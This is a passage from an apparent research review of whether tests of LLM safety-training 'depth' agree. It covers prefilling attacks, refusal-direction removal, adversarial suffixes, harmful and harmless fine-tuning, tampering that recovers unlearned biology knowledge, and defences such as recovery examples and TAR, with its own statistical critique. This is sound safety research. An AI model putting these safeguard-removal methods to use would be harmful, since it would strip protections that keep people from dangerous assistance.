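Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, come closer to comparing models. They gave Llama-2-7B four amounts of preference training, from 22,500 to 65,600 examples, and then trained each version on the GSM8K maths problems. For each weight matrix, they computed the change that safety training had made, ΔW_safe, and split it into patterns ordered by size. The largest k patterns define what they call the safety subspace. The share of a change M that lies in this subspace is

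R(M) = ‖Proj(M)‖ / ‖M‖,

where ‖·‖ is the overall size of a matrix and Proj keeps only the part in the subspace. They compared R(ΔW_safe) with R(ΔW_safe + ΔW_tune), where ΔW_tune is the change made by fine-tuning. The ratio of the second to the first shows how prominent the leading safety patterns remain.

The ratio fell below 1 in every case, and fell furthest in the versions that lost the most safety. After the maths training, the attack success rate was 33% for the version with the least safety training and 15% for the version with the most.

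The evidence that the ratio and the ASR are related comes from four versions of one model, given different amounts of safety training. More safety training could improve both without one influencing the other. The ratio can also fall when fine-tuning changes nothing inside the safety subspace. Suppose ΔW_safe has size 10, with a part of size 6 inside the subspace and a part of size 8 outside it, so that R is 0.6. Fine-tuning then adds a change of size 6 outside the subspace, at right angles to ΔW_safe. The total size becomes 11.7, R falls to 0.51 and the ratio is 0.86, although the part inside the subspace is the same. Like Guo and colleagues' sharpness, the ratio requires the fine-tuned weights, so it describes the loss of safety more than it predicts it.

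Perin and colleagues provide better evidence that the leading patterns matter by enlarging them before fine-tuning. In the version with the most safety training, this single change to the weights lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 52% to 7% after fine-tuning on Dolly, and from 63% to 9% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. It also halved the ASR after identity shifting, from 84.3% to 42.3%. In the version with the least safety training, however, it raised the ASR after identity shifting from 69.3% to 81.3%.

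The four models without this enlargement are the most useful for the ranking question. The table gives their ASRs after three kinds of fine-tuning, and all four had an ASR of zero beforehand.

| Model and amount of safety training | Maths problems (GSM8K) | General instructions (Alpaca) | Identity shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 22,500 examples | 47% | 69% | 69.3% |
| Llama-2, 65,600 examples | 11% | 32% | 84.3% |
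| Mistral, 22,500 examples | 12% | 80% | 48.3% |
| Mistral, 65,600 examples | 22% | 69% | 36.6% |

The Llama model with more safety training did best after both kinds of harmless training and worst after identity shifting. More safety training helped Mistral after identity shifting and after training on general instructions, but not after maths training. Four models are too few to establish a correlation, but they show that the ranking can depend on the fine-tuning data even when the starting safety and the benchmark are the same. Some of the differences may be noise, since Perin and colleagues report 33% and 15% in one place and 47% and 11% in another for what appear to be the same two Llama models after the same maths training.

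### The missing comparison across models

The obvious study would give a dozen or more safety-trained models a prefilling test and a representation test, fine-tune them all on the same harmless data, and check whether the earlier scores predict how much safety each model loses. A short literature search up to early December 2026 found no such study, though a longer search might.

The closest result addresses a different question. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained 64 versions of Qwen3-8B, each on a different set of six values, such as being honest and considerate towards third parties. Before training, they represented each value as the difference between the model's average activations on answers that supported it and on answers that opposed it. They called a set coherent if its six representations pointed in similar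 directions. After training, they added a message to the conversation that went against the values and checked whether the model returned to them.

Versions trained on more coherent sets of values resisted better, with a rank correlation of 0.43. When Liu and colleagues computed coherence from written descriptions of the values instead of from activations, the correlation was only 0.12 and not significant. So activations recorded before training can carry some information about robustness afterwards. But with 64 versions, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.43 correlation is roughly 0.2 to 0.6. All the versions also came from one model, and the outcome was resistance to prefilling. A representation that predicts this may not predict how much safety a model loses when a customer fine-tunes it on harmless data.

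### An outcome that is hard to measure

Even a good predictor would perform poorly if the outcome were unreliable. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two sets of general instructions. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the examples, and saved 150 versions. They tested each version on 440 harmful requests.

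Training on harmless data made both models substantially less safe with every seed, so the effect is real, though its size is less certain. The widest range was for Llama after four passes through Dolly, which fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests depending on the seed. Random sampling of answers could typically spread five identical models over as much as 5 points, and this was the widest of many ranges, so the seeds may not account for all nine points. Fine-tuned models also varied more than the originals when Fraser and colleagues repeated the same test. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the fine-tuned Llama models less safe on average but had no clear effect on Mistral.

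They then had Llama write its own answers to the training questions and trained it on those. This reduced safety far less than training on the answers supplied with the datasets, which suggests that unfamiliar content or style causes most of the loss. This result also complicates comparisons between models, because a dataset may resemble one model's normal output and not another's. The first model would then lose less safety even if its safety training held no more firmly.

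GPT-4o-mini became safer after the same kind of fine-tuning through OpenAI's commercial interface. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's service includes additional safeguards. If so, the score reflects the service as well as the model.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that even the direction of the effect can depend on the measurement. They fine-tuned four chat models on tasks with checkable answers and kept the version of each that did best on its task, as a customer probably would. The table gives the percentage of answers to 1,840 unsafe requests that Llama Guard, a classifier, labelled harmful.

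| Fine-tuned on | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| maths problems | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| science questions with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| multiple-choice questions | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| yes/no questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Qwen3-4B looks like the safest of the four after yes/no training and the least safe after multiple-choice training, but the 48.7% for multiple-choice training is misleading. That training had taught the Qwen models to answer with a single letter, and they often did so even when the request was dangerous. Llama Guard labelled many of these letters unsafe, although replying "B" to a request for instructions neither refuses it nor helps with it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking whether answers are coherent before interpreting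 a safety score. The same caution applies to low scores, because a one-word answer judged safe isn't evidence that the model still refuses.

Even when answers are coherent, the conclusion can depend on the benchmark and the judge. After training on maths, Llama-3.1-8B looked considerably safer than the original model on one set of requests and less safe on another. As the smallest Llama model was trained on general instructions, it complied with more requests, but Llama Guard classified fewer of its answers as harmful. Both trends can be correct, because an answer can comply with a request without containing anything dangerous.

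Researchers must also choose whether to rank models by how safe they are after fine-tuning or by how much safety they have lost. After the maths training, Qwen3-4B ranks third of the four models by final score but first by change, because it started badly and improved by 18.5 points. The final score matters more to a customer choosing a model. The change is closer to the idea of depth, though a model that began with little safety has little to lose.

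Noise limits how well any test can predict either score. A range of nine points across five seeds corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the true differences between models have the same standard deviation, a single fine-tuning run has a reliability of 0.5. A prefilling test with a reliability of 0.8 could then correlate at most √(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.63, with the outcome, even if both measured the same property. Averaging five runs per model would raise that maximum to about 0.82.

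## Whether the tests rank the same models the same way

Two studies that ran many attacks on many models are the closest available check on whether depth tests agree. Che and colleagues ran 11 attacks on 65 versions of one model whose knowledge of hazardous biology they had tried to suppress, then did the same with nine versions trained to refuse. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 models.

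Both studies include fine-tuning tests and at least one test that disturbs a model's internal numbers, but neither includes a prefilling or decoding test. They can therefore show whether tampering tests agree with one another, and the study by Che and colleagues can also show whether those tests agree with text attacks. Neither study can show whether depth along the response is related to depth in the weights.

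### Eleven attacks on 65 versions of one model

Che and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and applied eight published methods of unlearning, or training meant to suppress particular knowledge. They saved eight versions of the model at equal intervals during each method's training. One more version, released by the inventors of a method called TAR, brought the total to 65.

They measured the suppressed knowledge with a multiple-choice biology test on which guessing scores about 25%. The original model scored 70%, and the best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%. They measured an attack's success by how many points it raised that score.

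Five of the attacks changed only the input. Two of these search for an effective string using the model's gradients, and the other three do without gradients. The six tampering attacks were:

- a disturbance of the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for the tokens
- a disturbance of the activations in an early layer
- pruning, which removed the 15% of weights that mattered least
- fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text
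- adversarial fine-tuning of all the weights on biology papers
- adversarial fine-tuning by LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead

Adversarial fine-tuning was by far the most damaging attack. A single training step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology recovered more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Knowledge that returns after one step was hidden, not erased, so unlearning resembles safety training in that respect. But an unlearned model picks the wrong letter instead of refusing, so these 65 versions have no equivalent of a refusal's first few tokens for an attack to get past.

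### Three components are not one

Testing 65 models against 11 attacks gives 715 results, and principal component analysis shows how many numbers per model are needed to reproduce them. The first component is the weighted sum of the results that captures the most variation, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. If every model gained twice as many points under one attack as under another, a single number per model would reproduce both results exactly.

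Three components captured 89% of the variation. Che and colleagues conclude that resistance lies in a "low-dimensional robustness subspace" and that the attacks exploit related mechanisms. In a talk, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, co-author Casper says, more modestly, that the attacks don't seem to be doing completely different things.

The modest version is probably right. The three largest components capture 89% of the variation. If 11 equally variable attacks had nothing in common, those components would still capture roughly 40% across 65 unrelated models by fitting noise. But these models share a parent, and the eight versions from each method are snapshots of a single training run. With only nine unrelated models, noise alone would give about 70%, and the right baseline is somewhere between those two figures.

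If alignment depth were one property, the tests would have to share a single component, so finding that they share a few is not enough. The first component here separated the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from the other nine, so it does not look like a general resistance to disturbance.

Part of that separation may come from how the results were scaled. The researchers describe centring the results but not putting them on a common scale, which gives more weight to attacks whose results vary more. Suppose two unrelated attacks have results with standard deviations of 12 and 4 points. The first component then captures 144/(144 + 16), or 90%, of the variation, even though it reflects only one of the attacks. Fine-tuning typically raised scores far more than text attacks did, so it could have produced a separate component just because it was stronger.

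Another, more mundane explanation for the shared variation is that an attack can recover only what the training suppressed. An early version that still scored 60% can gain about 10 points before it matches the original model, while a later one at 25% can gain about 45. Every attack will therefore tend to look stronger on later versions, whatever its mechanism. The analysis gave more weight to versions with better unlearning scores, which are higher when training suppresses biology knowledge without harming other abilities. This weighting reduces the problem, but I doubt it removes it.

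### Which attacks agree

The five input attacks gave similar results across the 65 versions, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. The tampering attacks correlated less strongly, both with the input attacks and with one another. When Che and colleagues grouped the attacks by how similar their results were, attacks with similar algorithms mostly ended up in the same group, with two exceptions.

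The two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning resembled each other less than the input attacks resembled the disturbances of activations. This does not fit Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, by which tests with nearly the same procedure should agree most. Harmless fine-tuning and pruning also grouped with the gradient-free text attacks rather than with adversarial fine-tuning. A model's result after training on harmful data was therefore a poor guide to its result after training on harmless data, much as in the Llama-2 and Mistral models that Perin and colleagues fine-tuned.

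These correlations don't rule out a single factor. If the input attacks loaded on it at 0.95 and the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks at 0.4, the input attacks would correlate at 0.90 with one another and at 0.38 with the fine-tuning attacks. The fine-tuning attacks would correlate at 0.16 with each other. But the factor would account for only 16% of the variation in each fine-tuning attack's results, so fine-tuning would be a poor test of it.

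The close agreement among input attacks may also be partly due to the shared parent. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 input attacks on ten models from different developers and found that success rates were extremely uneven. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average ASR was 9.13% and half the attacks never worked, but one succeeded 82% of the time and another 51.1%. The paper warns that a single robustness score can hide such weak spots.

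A model's results can vary between attacks without changing its rank, though. The attack that succeeded 82% of the time against gpt-oss-120b succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose average attack success rate was 78.8%. So gpt-oss-120b was still the more resistant of the two, even on the attack that worked best against it. Showing disagreement about rank would require cases where the order reverses.

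### A limit that doesn't rank

Adversarial fine-tuning did give a cautious estimate of what attacks through the input text could achieve. Che and colleagues compared the stronger of the two fine-tuning results for each version with the best of the five input attacks, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 versions. On 60 of the 65, it also matched or beat an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from the people building the defences.

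The published results for the best version from each method show that we can infer little about how the models rank from such a limit. The table gives scores on the biology test.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
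| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |

Tampering attacks did better than text attacks in all eight rows, but the rank correlation between the last two columns is −0.16, calculated here from the published figures. Gradient difference ranks best under text attacks and second worst under tampering.

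The result depends on how the attacks are scored. Che and colleagues generally use the increase over the starting score, and ranking the eight models that way changes the correlation from −0.16 to +0.31. Two of the models, gradient difference and TAR, often struggled to write fluently, and dropping them changes the two correlations to −0.23 and +0.06. With so few models, none of these figures is precise. A correlation of −0.16 across eight models is compatible with anything from about −0.8 to 0.6, so the table can't establish that the rankings are unrelated.

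The limit is also hard to use for prediction, because the gap between the tampering score and the text score ranges from 7 points for TAR to 40 for gradient difference. Apart from TAR, every method ends between 57% and 71% after tampering, close to the original model's 70%, so tampering removes most of the differences between methods before they are ranked.

### Predicting text attacks from tampering

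Across the 65 versions, some tampering attacks correlated positively with the best input attack: disturbing embeddings or activations, pruning, and harmless fine-tuning. Correlations with the institute's secret attack were weaker, but those for pruning and harmless fine-tuning persisted. The researchers report very small p-values but warn readers not to treat them as formal tests, because the 65 points aren't independent.

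They also asked whether tampering results would add anything for someone who already had text-attack results. They fitted regressions to predict the result of the worst text attack on each version, holding out one unlearning method at a time so that each prediction was for a method the regression hadn't seen. With four predictors, adding tampering results raised the prediction score from 0.77 to 0.83. The paper's text calls this score r, the correlation, but the plot shows R², the share of variation explained. If the plot is right, the correlations are about 0.88 and 0.91.

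The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because in each case the researchers reported the best set of predictors. With one input attack held out, there are only five ways to choose four predictors from the remaining five. Adding six tampering attacks to the pool raises that to 330. The best of 330 sets will tend to predict better than the best of five, even if the tampering attacks add no information.

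The researchers' list of the five best sets of three predictors has a similar problem. All five include a tampering attack, which they take as support for testing with varied attacks. But 200 of the 220 possible sets of three from the 12 attacks include tampering, so five sets picked at random would all include it about 62% of the time.

Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions of how a model responds to the average text attack, as opposed to the worst one. This fits the high correlations among input attacks, since a model's response to one text attack is the best guide to its response to another.

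Tampering results were also less predictive when the task changed. Che and colleagues used a separate biology evaluation from the UK institute, whose scores correlated at 0.64 with the original test, and checked whether tampering results could predict the part of those scores that the original test didn't explain. Only pruning and harmless fine-tuning showed more than a weak relationship. Tampering results on one set of questions may therefore be informative about other attacks on those questions but much less so about other questions.

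### Nine models trained to refuse

The experiment on refusal is more closely related to alignment depth, but much smaller. Che and colleagues collected nine published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The nine included the original, a version trained to stop partway through a harmful answer, one trained to refuse while its activations were disturbed, and one trained to withstand fine-tuning. The ninth was an "uncensored" version, trained to comply with everything.

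Three components captured 96% of the variation in attack success. This is weaker evidence than the 89% for unlearning, because nine models allow at most eight components, and the top three would capture about 70% of the variation from noise alone.

All 11 attacks had positive weights on the first component, so a model that did badly on one attack tended to do badly on the others, as we would expect if alignment depth were one property. But the uncensored model could have produced much of this pattern. It complies under every attack, and because it also complied beforehand, each attack raises its compliance only a little. It therefore differs from the other eight models in the same direction on all 11 tests, whether we measure total compliance or the increase. Repeating the analysis without it would show how much of the pattern remains among the models that were trained to refuse.

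The researchers found no clear correlation between the results of tampering and those of the best text attack. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. Fine-tuning still did better than the best text attack on every model except the uncensored one.

In this small set, the success rate of tampering attacks was an upper limit for the single-turn attacks but did not clearly correlate with their success. It did correlate with the success of Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack by Haize Labs, but Cascade was often more successful than the tampering attacks. A developer who had treated the fine-tuning result as the worst case would therefore have been too optimistic.

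### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

Hossain and colleagues avoid the problem of a single parent model by testing 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The models range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and include base models, chat models and five versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences. Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model. Two of these use harmless text, two use harmful examples, one uses harmful examples in French, and three combine harmful examples with a jailbreak prompt. The ninth attack perturbs the embeddings.

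Agreement among eight kinds of fine-tuning would be closer to reliability than to convergent validity. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes a related criticism of tampering research in general. It argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete notion of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources.

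The benchmark tests attacks more thoroughly than earlier work did. For nearly every combination of model and fine-tuning attack, the researchers ran 40 trials with different training settings. They kept the most harmful result among the trials that didn't lower the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%. This matters for ranking because the same settings might work well on one model and poorly on another, and the difference would look like a difference in depth.

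The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model refuses and, if it doesn't, how specific and convincing its answer is. After malicious tampering, the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged between 0.82 and 0.85, leaving little difference to rank them by. Their scores were further apart in an earlier version of the benchmark, which used far less harmful data: Llama-3-8B's base version averaged 0.70, Qwen3-8B 0.74, Llama-3-8B-Instruct 0.77 and Qwen3-8B's base version 0.83.

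So the strongest attack isn't necessarily the best test of depth. A developer who wants to know how much damage an attack could do should attack as hard as possible, but a researcher who wants to rank models needs an attack that breaks only some of them. This is the restricted-range problem again, but here the tester can reduce it by training for fewer steps or on fewer examples.

In the earlier version, the models' order also differs slightly between the two tests. Among the two Llama models and Qwen3-8B, Llama's base version had the lowest average under malicious tampering. After fine-tuning on harmless text, Qwen3-8B had the lowest, at 0.34, compared with 0.41 to 0.62 for the versions of Llama-3-8B. Hossain and colleagues caution that the differences under malicious tampering are often small and may not be statistically significant, so this is at most weak evidence that the tests disagree.

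### Whether post-training helps

The contrast between model families is clearer. The table gives average scores after malicious tampering, assigned by a small model trained to reproduce the benchmark's scoring. Lower scores are safer.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
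| Llama-3-1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Post-training lowered the score at all four sizes of Qwen3 and raised it at all three sizes of Llama-3. The refusal rates don't support the conclusion that Qwen's safety training goes deeper. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-8B refused 11% of requests and its base version refused 10%, while Llama-3-8B and its base version both refused 10%. The score differences at 8B come mainly from how detailed and persuasive the harmful answers were. Only Qwen3-4B refused much more often than its base version, at 15% against 9%.

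Llama's post-trained versions probably score worse than its base versions because they are better at answering questions. The researchers read ten answers from each of several models and found that Llama's base versions often continued the user's prompt instead of answering it, and sometimes still did so after tampering. A model that does this gets a low harmfulness score even if it has had no safety training.

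Size has the same effect. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.76 on the benchmark's main scoring and the 8-billion-parameter base version averaged 0.84, though their refusal rates were similar, at 12% and 10%. The smaller model looks more resistant mostly because its harmful answers are lower in quality. Ranking models by this score therefore partly ranks them from least to most capable, so two tampering tests could produce the same ranking without either one measuring depth.

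Among the defended models, only the one trained with TAR stood out on refusal. After malicious tampering, it refused 38% of requests, compared with about 10% for the undefended model. But it scored just 18% on the general test, where the other published defences scored at least 40%, and few developers would accept that loss in exchange for more durable refusals. Part of the loss occurred because the model did not give answers in the required format, though a more forgiving grader raised its score only to 24%.

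### Disagreement between benchmarks

The rank correlations in *TamperBench* compare safety benchmarks, not attacks. The researchers ran eight attacks on each of six models and measured how much each attack changed each model's results on several benchmarks. Across these 48 pairings, changes on StrongREJECT, the main benchmark, correlated at 0.71 with changes on JailbreakBench, 0.66 with SafetyGap and 0.54 with a score for breaches of usage policy.

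These benchmarks differ in their requests as well as their scoring, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the judge. But they suggest that if one laboratory ran a fine-tuning test with StrongREJECT and another ran the same test with the policy score, their results might correlate at only about 0.54. A correlation of 0.5 between two different depth tests, each scored on its own benchmark, would then be close to the highest anyone could expect.

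The same 48 pairings offer a rough check on whether the safety benchmarks measure something distinct from general capability. Changes in harmfulness correlated at −0.39 with changes on the general test, so tampering that made models more harmful also tended to make them less capable. The safety benchmarks correlate more strongly with one another, at 0.54, but the difference in strength is small for 48 pairings that come from only six models. Hossain and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they call harmfulness and capability largely independent.

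## What happens to the other tests when training improves one

Researchers can use training methods to check whether alignment depth is a common cause of the results on different tests. They train a model to do better on one test, then rerun the others to see which results have changed.

### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind on Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each of 256 harmful requests, they collected a harmful answer from a jailbroken copy of the model and a refusal from the original. Half of the time, they trained the model to refuse straight after the request. The other half, they inserted the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, so that the model learned to break off and refuse. They call these safety recovery examples. Most of each training batch was ordinary instructions with the original model's answers, which kept the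 model useful.

The table gives the ASR before and after this training. The last five rows give the ASR after each version was fine-tuned further. Backdoor training teaches a model to comply with harmful requests that contain a secret phrase.

| Test | Original | Recovery-trained | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% | 93% |
| prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% | 92% |
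| sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% | 79% |
| adversarial suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% | 50% |
| fine-tuning: chat summaries (Samsum) | 23.4% | 2.1% | 91% |
| fine-tuning: database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 75% |
| fine-tuning: harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 38% |
| fine-tuning: identity shifting | 79.5% | 53.9% | 32% |
| fine-tuning: backdoor, with the phrase | 90.9% | 80.0% | 12% |

Every result improved, although the training included only one of these disturbances. The size of the improvement also depended on the requests. On each attack's original set of requests, the suffix attack's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, and the sampling attack's fell from 84.3% to 1.0%.

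The drop after harmless fine-tuning is the most surprising, because the recovery examples don't train a model to withstand changes to its weights. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, by a second team, found the same thing. Recovery training on Llama-2 cut prefilling success from 23.0% to 0.8%, and the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning on Dolly from 21.4% to 4.4%. But gradually raising the learning rate at the start of fine-tuning had protected the original model almost as well on Samsum. The ability to recover may not last, since harmless training quickly weakened it in the Gemma model that *Any-Depth Alignment* tested.

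Half of the harmful examples in this experiment were ordinary refusals, so the recovery-trained model also received more of the usual safety training. Some of the improvement could have come from this extra training.

### Training recovery and removal separately

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) included the missing control by training some models on ordinary refusals alone and others on the same data with harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens added. The paper also introduced a form of removal training, which deletes the refusal direction from the model's activations while the model learns to refuse. The deletions happen at randomly chosen layers and tokens, with a one-in-four chance at each point, so the model has to learn to refuse without relying on that direction. The full method, DeepRefusal, combines removal training with recovery examples.

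The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The removal test computes the refusal direction separately for each version of the model and deletes it everywhere. The code attack disguises requests as programming tasks.

| Added training | Prefilling | Removal | Suffix | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.8% | 92.5% | 24.0% | 87.1% |
| ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 83.5% | 62.0% | 58.8% |
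| refusals and recovery examples | 3.0% | 77.7% | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| refusals and removal training | 83.7% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 5.2% |
| all three | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Recovery examples nearly eliminated successful prefilling attacks but left removal almost as effective as before. Removal training did the reverse. So once a developer has trained for one of these tests, a good score on it is poor evidence about the other. There may still be a deeper property that neither kind of training changed.

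For the suffix attack, by contrast, either ingredient alone reduced the success rate from 62% to 50%, and the two together reduced it to 2%. This may be because the search for a suffix exploits whichever weakness remains. However, Xie and colleagues used at most 100 requests for this attack, so the smaller differences could be noise.

The control mattered most in Llama-2. The code attack's success rate fell from 49.0% to 1.2% after training with recovery examples, but it fell to 0.4% after training with ordinary refusals alone. Without the control, readers would have wrongly credited the recovery examples with the drop. Prefilling success, by contrast, rose from 30.1% to 64.5% with ordinary refusals and fell to 0.2% with recovery examples.

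Xie and colleagues also tested two defences developed by other groups. On Llama-3, latent adversarial training stopped every prefilling attack, but removal still succeeded 91.0% of the time, even though this defence teaches a model to refuse while its activations are disturbed. Circuit breakers, which disrupt the activations that accompany harmful answers, cut prefilling success to 0.6% and removal success to 1.2%.

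These two defences and the five rows of the table make seven versions of Llama-3. Across all seven, the rank correlation between the prefilling and removal tests is only 0.11. If we exclude latent adversarial training and the version with removal training but no recovery examples, the other five rank in the same order on both tests. Whether the tests appear to agree therefore depends on how many specialised defences a study includes.

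Circuit breakers are the best evidence here for a link between the tests, because they don't specifically train for either. The link was weaker in Llama-2, where prefilling success fell to 5.4% but removal still worked 66.0% of the time. Circuit breakers also tend to make a model produce nonsense, which would lower the score on any test that counts harmful answers. Xie and colleagues report that accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.4% to 42.8% in Llama-3. They give the same 42.8% and the same general-knowledge score for Mistral with circuit breakers, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

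They also varied the probability setting p that controls how often training deletes the direction (0.5 in the full method).

| p | Removal, fresh direction | Removal, original direction | Suffix | Code | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 76.6% | 50.0% | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 56.6% | 34.0% | 14.0% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 11.1% | 22.0% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 28.5% |
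| 1 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 49.5% |

At p = 0.3, the model still refused when the original model's refusal direction, the one deleted in training, was removed. But it still depended on some direction, because removing a freshly computed one worked 73.5% of the time. A tester who reused the old direction would have wrongly concluded that removal no longer worked. The model already resisted the code attack almost completely at this setting, so that resistance did not depend on passing the removal test with a fresh direction.

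At p = 1, the model refused half of a set of harmless requests, so some of its resistance may be a general readiness to refuse. That explanation is less convincing at p = 0.5, where the model refused 28.5% of harmless requests, compared with 39.5% for the version trained only on ordinary refusals.

### Suppressing harmful tokens further into the answer

Changing the order of the training data can also extend the effect of safety training past the opening, as recovery examples do. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* does this with a method called Staged-Competence, which sorts pairs of safe and unsafe answers by difficulty. A pair counts as easy if the model's own answer already resembles the safe one more than the unsafe one. Preference training then runs in three stages from easy to hard, and the model from each stage becomes the reference for the next.

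The experiments started from versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B with their built-in refusals removed. Ordinary preference training lowered the log-probability of harmful tokens at positions 20 to 100 by an average of 3.3, while Staged-Competence lowered it by 9.0 using the same data. This means Staged-Competence made a typical harmful token about 8,100 times less likely, compared with 27 times for ordinary training.

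The success rate of attacks using a 20-token harmful opening fell from 60.0% to 23.5% in Qwen, from 41.6% to 29.1% in Llama and from 34.2% to 15.3% in Yi. The suffix attack also became less effective on all three models. Refusals of harmless requests stayed near zero and general-knowledge scores fell by at most 3 points, so neither over-refusal nor lost capability explains much of the improvement.

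Some prefilling attacks were still judged successful despite an 8,100-fold suppression. A model can word a harmful answer differently. The judge also read the supplied opening along with the model's continuation, so some of these successes may reflect harmful text that the tester wrote.

Prefilling and suffix results usually improved together across the paper's five training methods. Their rank correlation was 0.9 for Llama and Yi but 0.4 for Qwen. On Qwen, an earlier staged method, Curri-DPO, ranked second on prefilling (43.0%, where lower is better) but last on suffixes (34.3%). Another method had a similar prefilling result (44.6%) but a much better suffix result (21.7%).

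Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, combined recovery examples with a penalty on harmful answers. A weighted version emphasizes the tokens that turn an answer toward refusal. It cut the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama-3-8B from 54.7% to 3.4% and that of suffix attacks from 30.7% to 9.3%. The success rate of attacks spread over several turns of conversation fell much less, from 52.1% to 44.7%.

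Zhao, Cai and colleagues write that the rankings are consistent across attacks and that prefilling is a reliable measure of overall robustness, but their table has a clear exception. Prefilling succeeded 33.8% of the time against a model trained with circuit breakers, far more often than against any of their recovery-trained models, yet that model had the lowest ASR on all three of the other attacks. In Xie and colleagues' test, circuit breakers had done very well against prefilling. The two teams used different requests, openings and judges, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

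The training also extended the divergence from the base model further into the answer, and the weighted version had both the largest divergence and the best prefilling result. That fits the idea of depth along the response, but the researchers measured divergence on the training data, where training on harmful openings would be expected to produce it.

### Defences built against fine-tuning

The experiments so far mostly improved resistance to prefilling. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested what else two defences designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning protected against. TAR repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacked model still prefers refusals. SEAM arranges the weights so that training on harmful data damages the model's general abilities.

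They also designed a form of removal training. It finds the layer where deleting the refusal direction does the most harm, and makes harmful answers less likely when the direction is deleted there. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests. The fine-tuning data was 10% harmful.

| Defence | After fine-tuning | After removal |
|---|---|---|
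| none | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| removal training | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and removal training | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and removal training | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Training against removal had no effect on the fine-tuning result when used alone. TAR, which trains against fine-tuning, somewhat improved the results of both tests. Across the six versions, the rank correlation between the two tests is −0.03. SEAM provides little evidence about transfer in either direction, because it barely improved the fine-tuning result it was designed to improve.

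Kuo and colleagues found that removal training did transfer to prefilling in a smaller model, Gemma-3-1B. The success rate of removal fell from 93% to 49% and that of prefilling from 20% to 5%, though the model also began to refuse 11% of harmless instructions. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, prefilling still succeeded 83.7% of the time after removal training. The results probably differ partly because Kuo and colleagues prefilled a short, generic, agreeable opening that worked only 20% of the time before training. Their training also lowers the probability of harmful answers directly, whereas Xie and colleagues' training teaches refusals.

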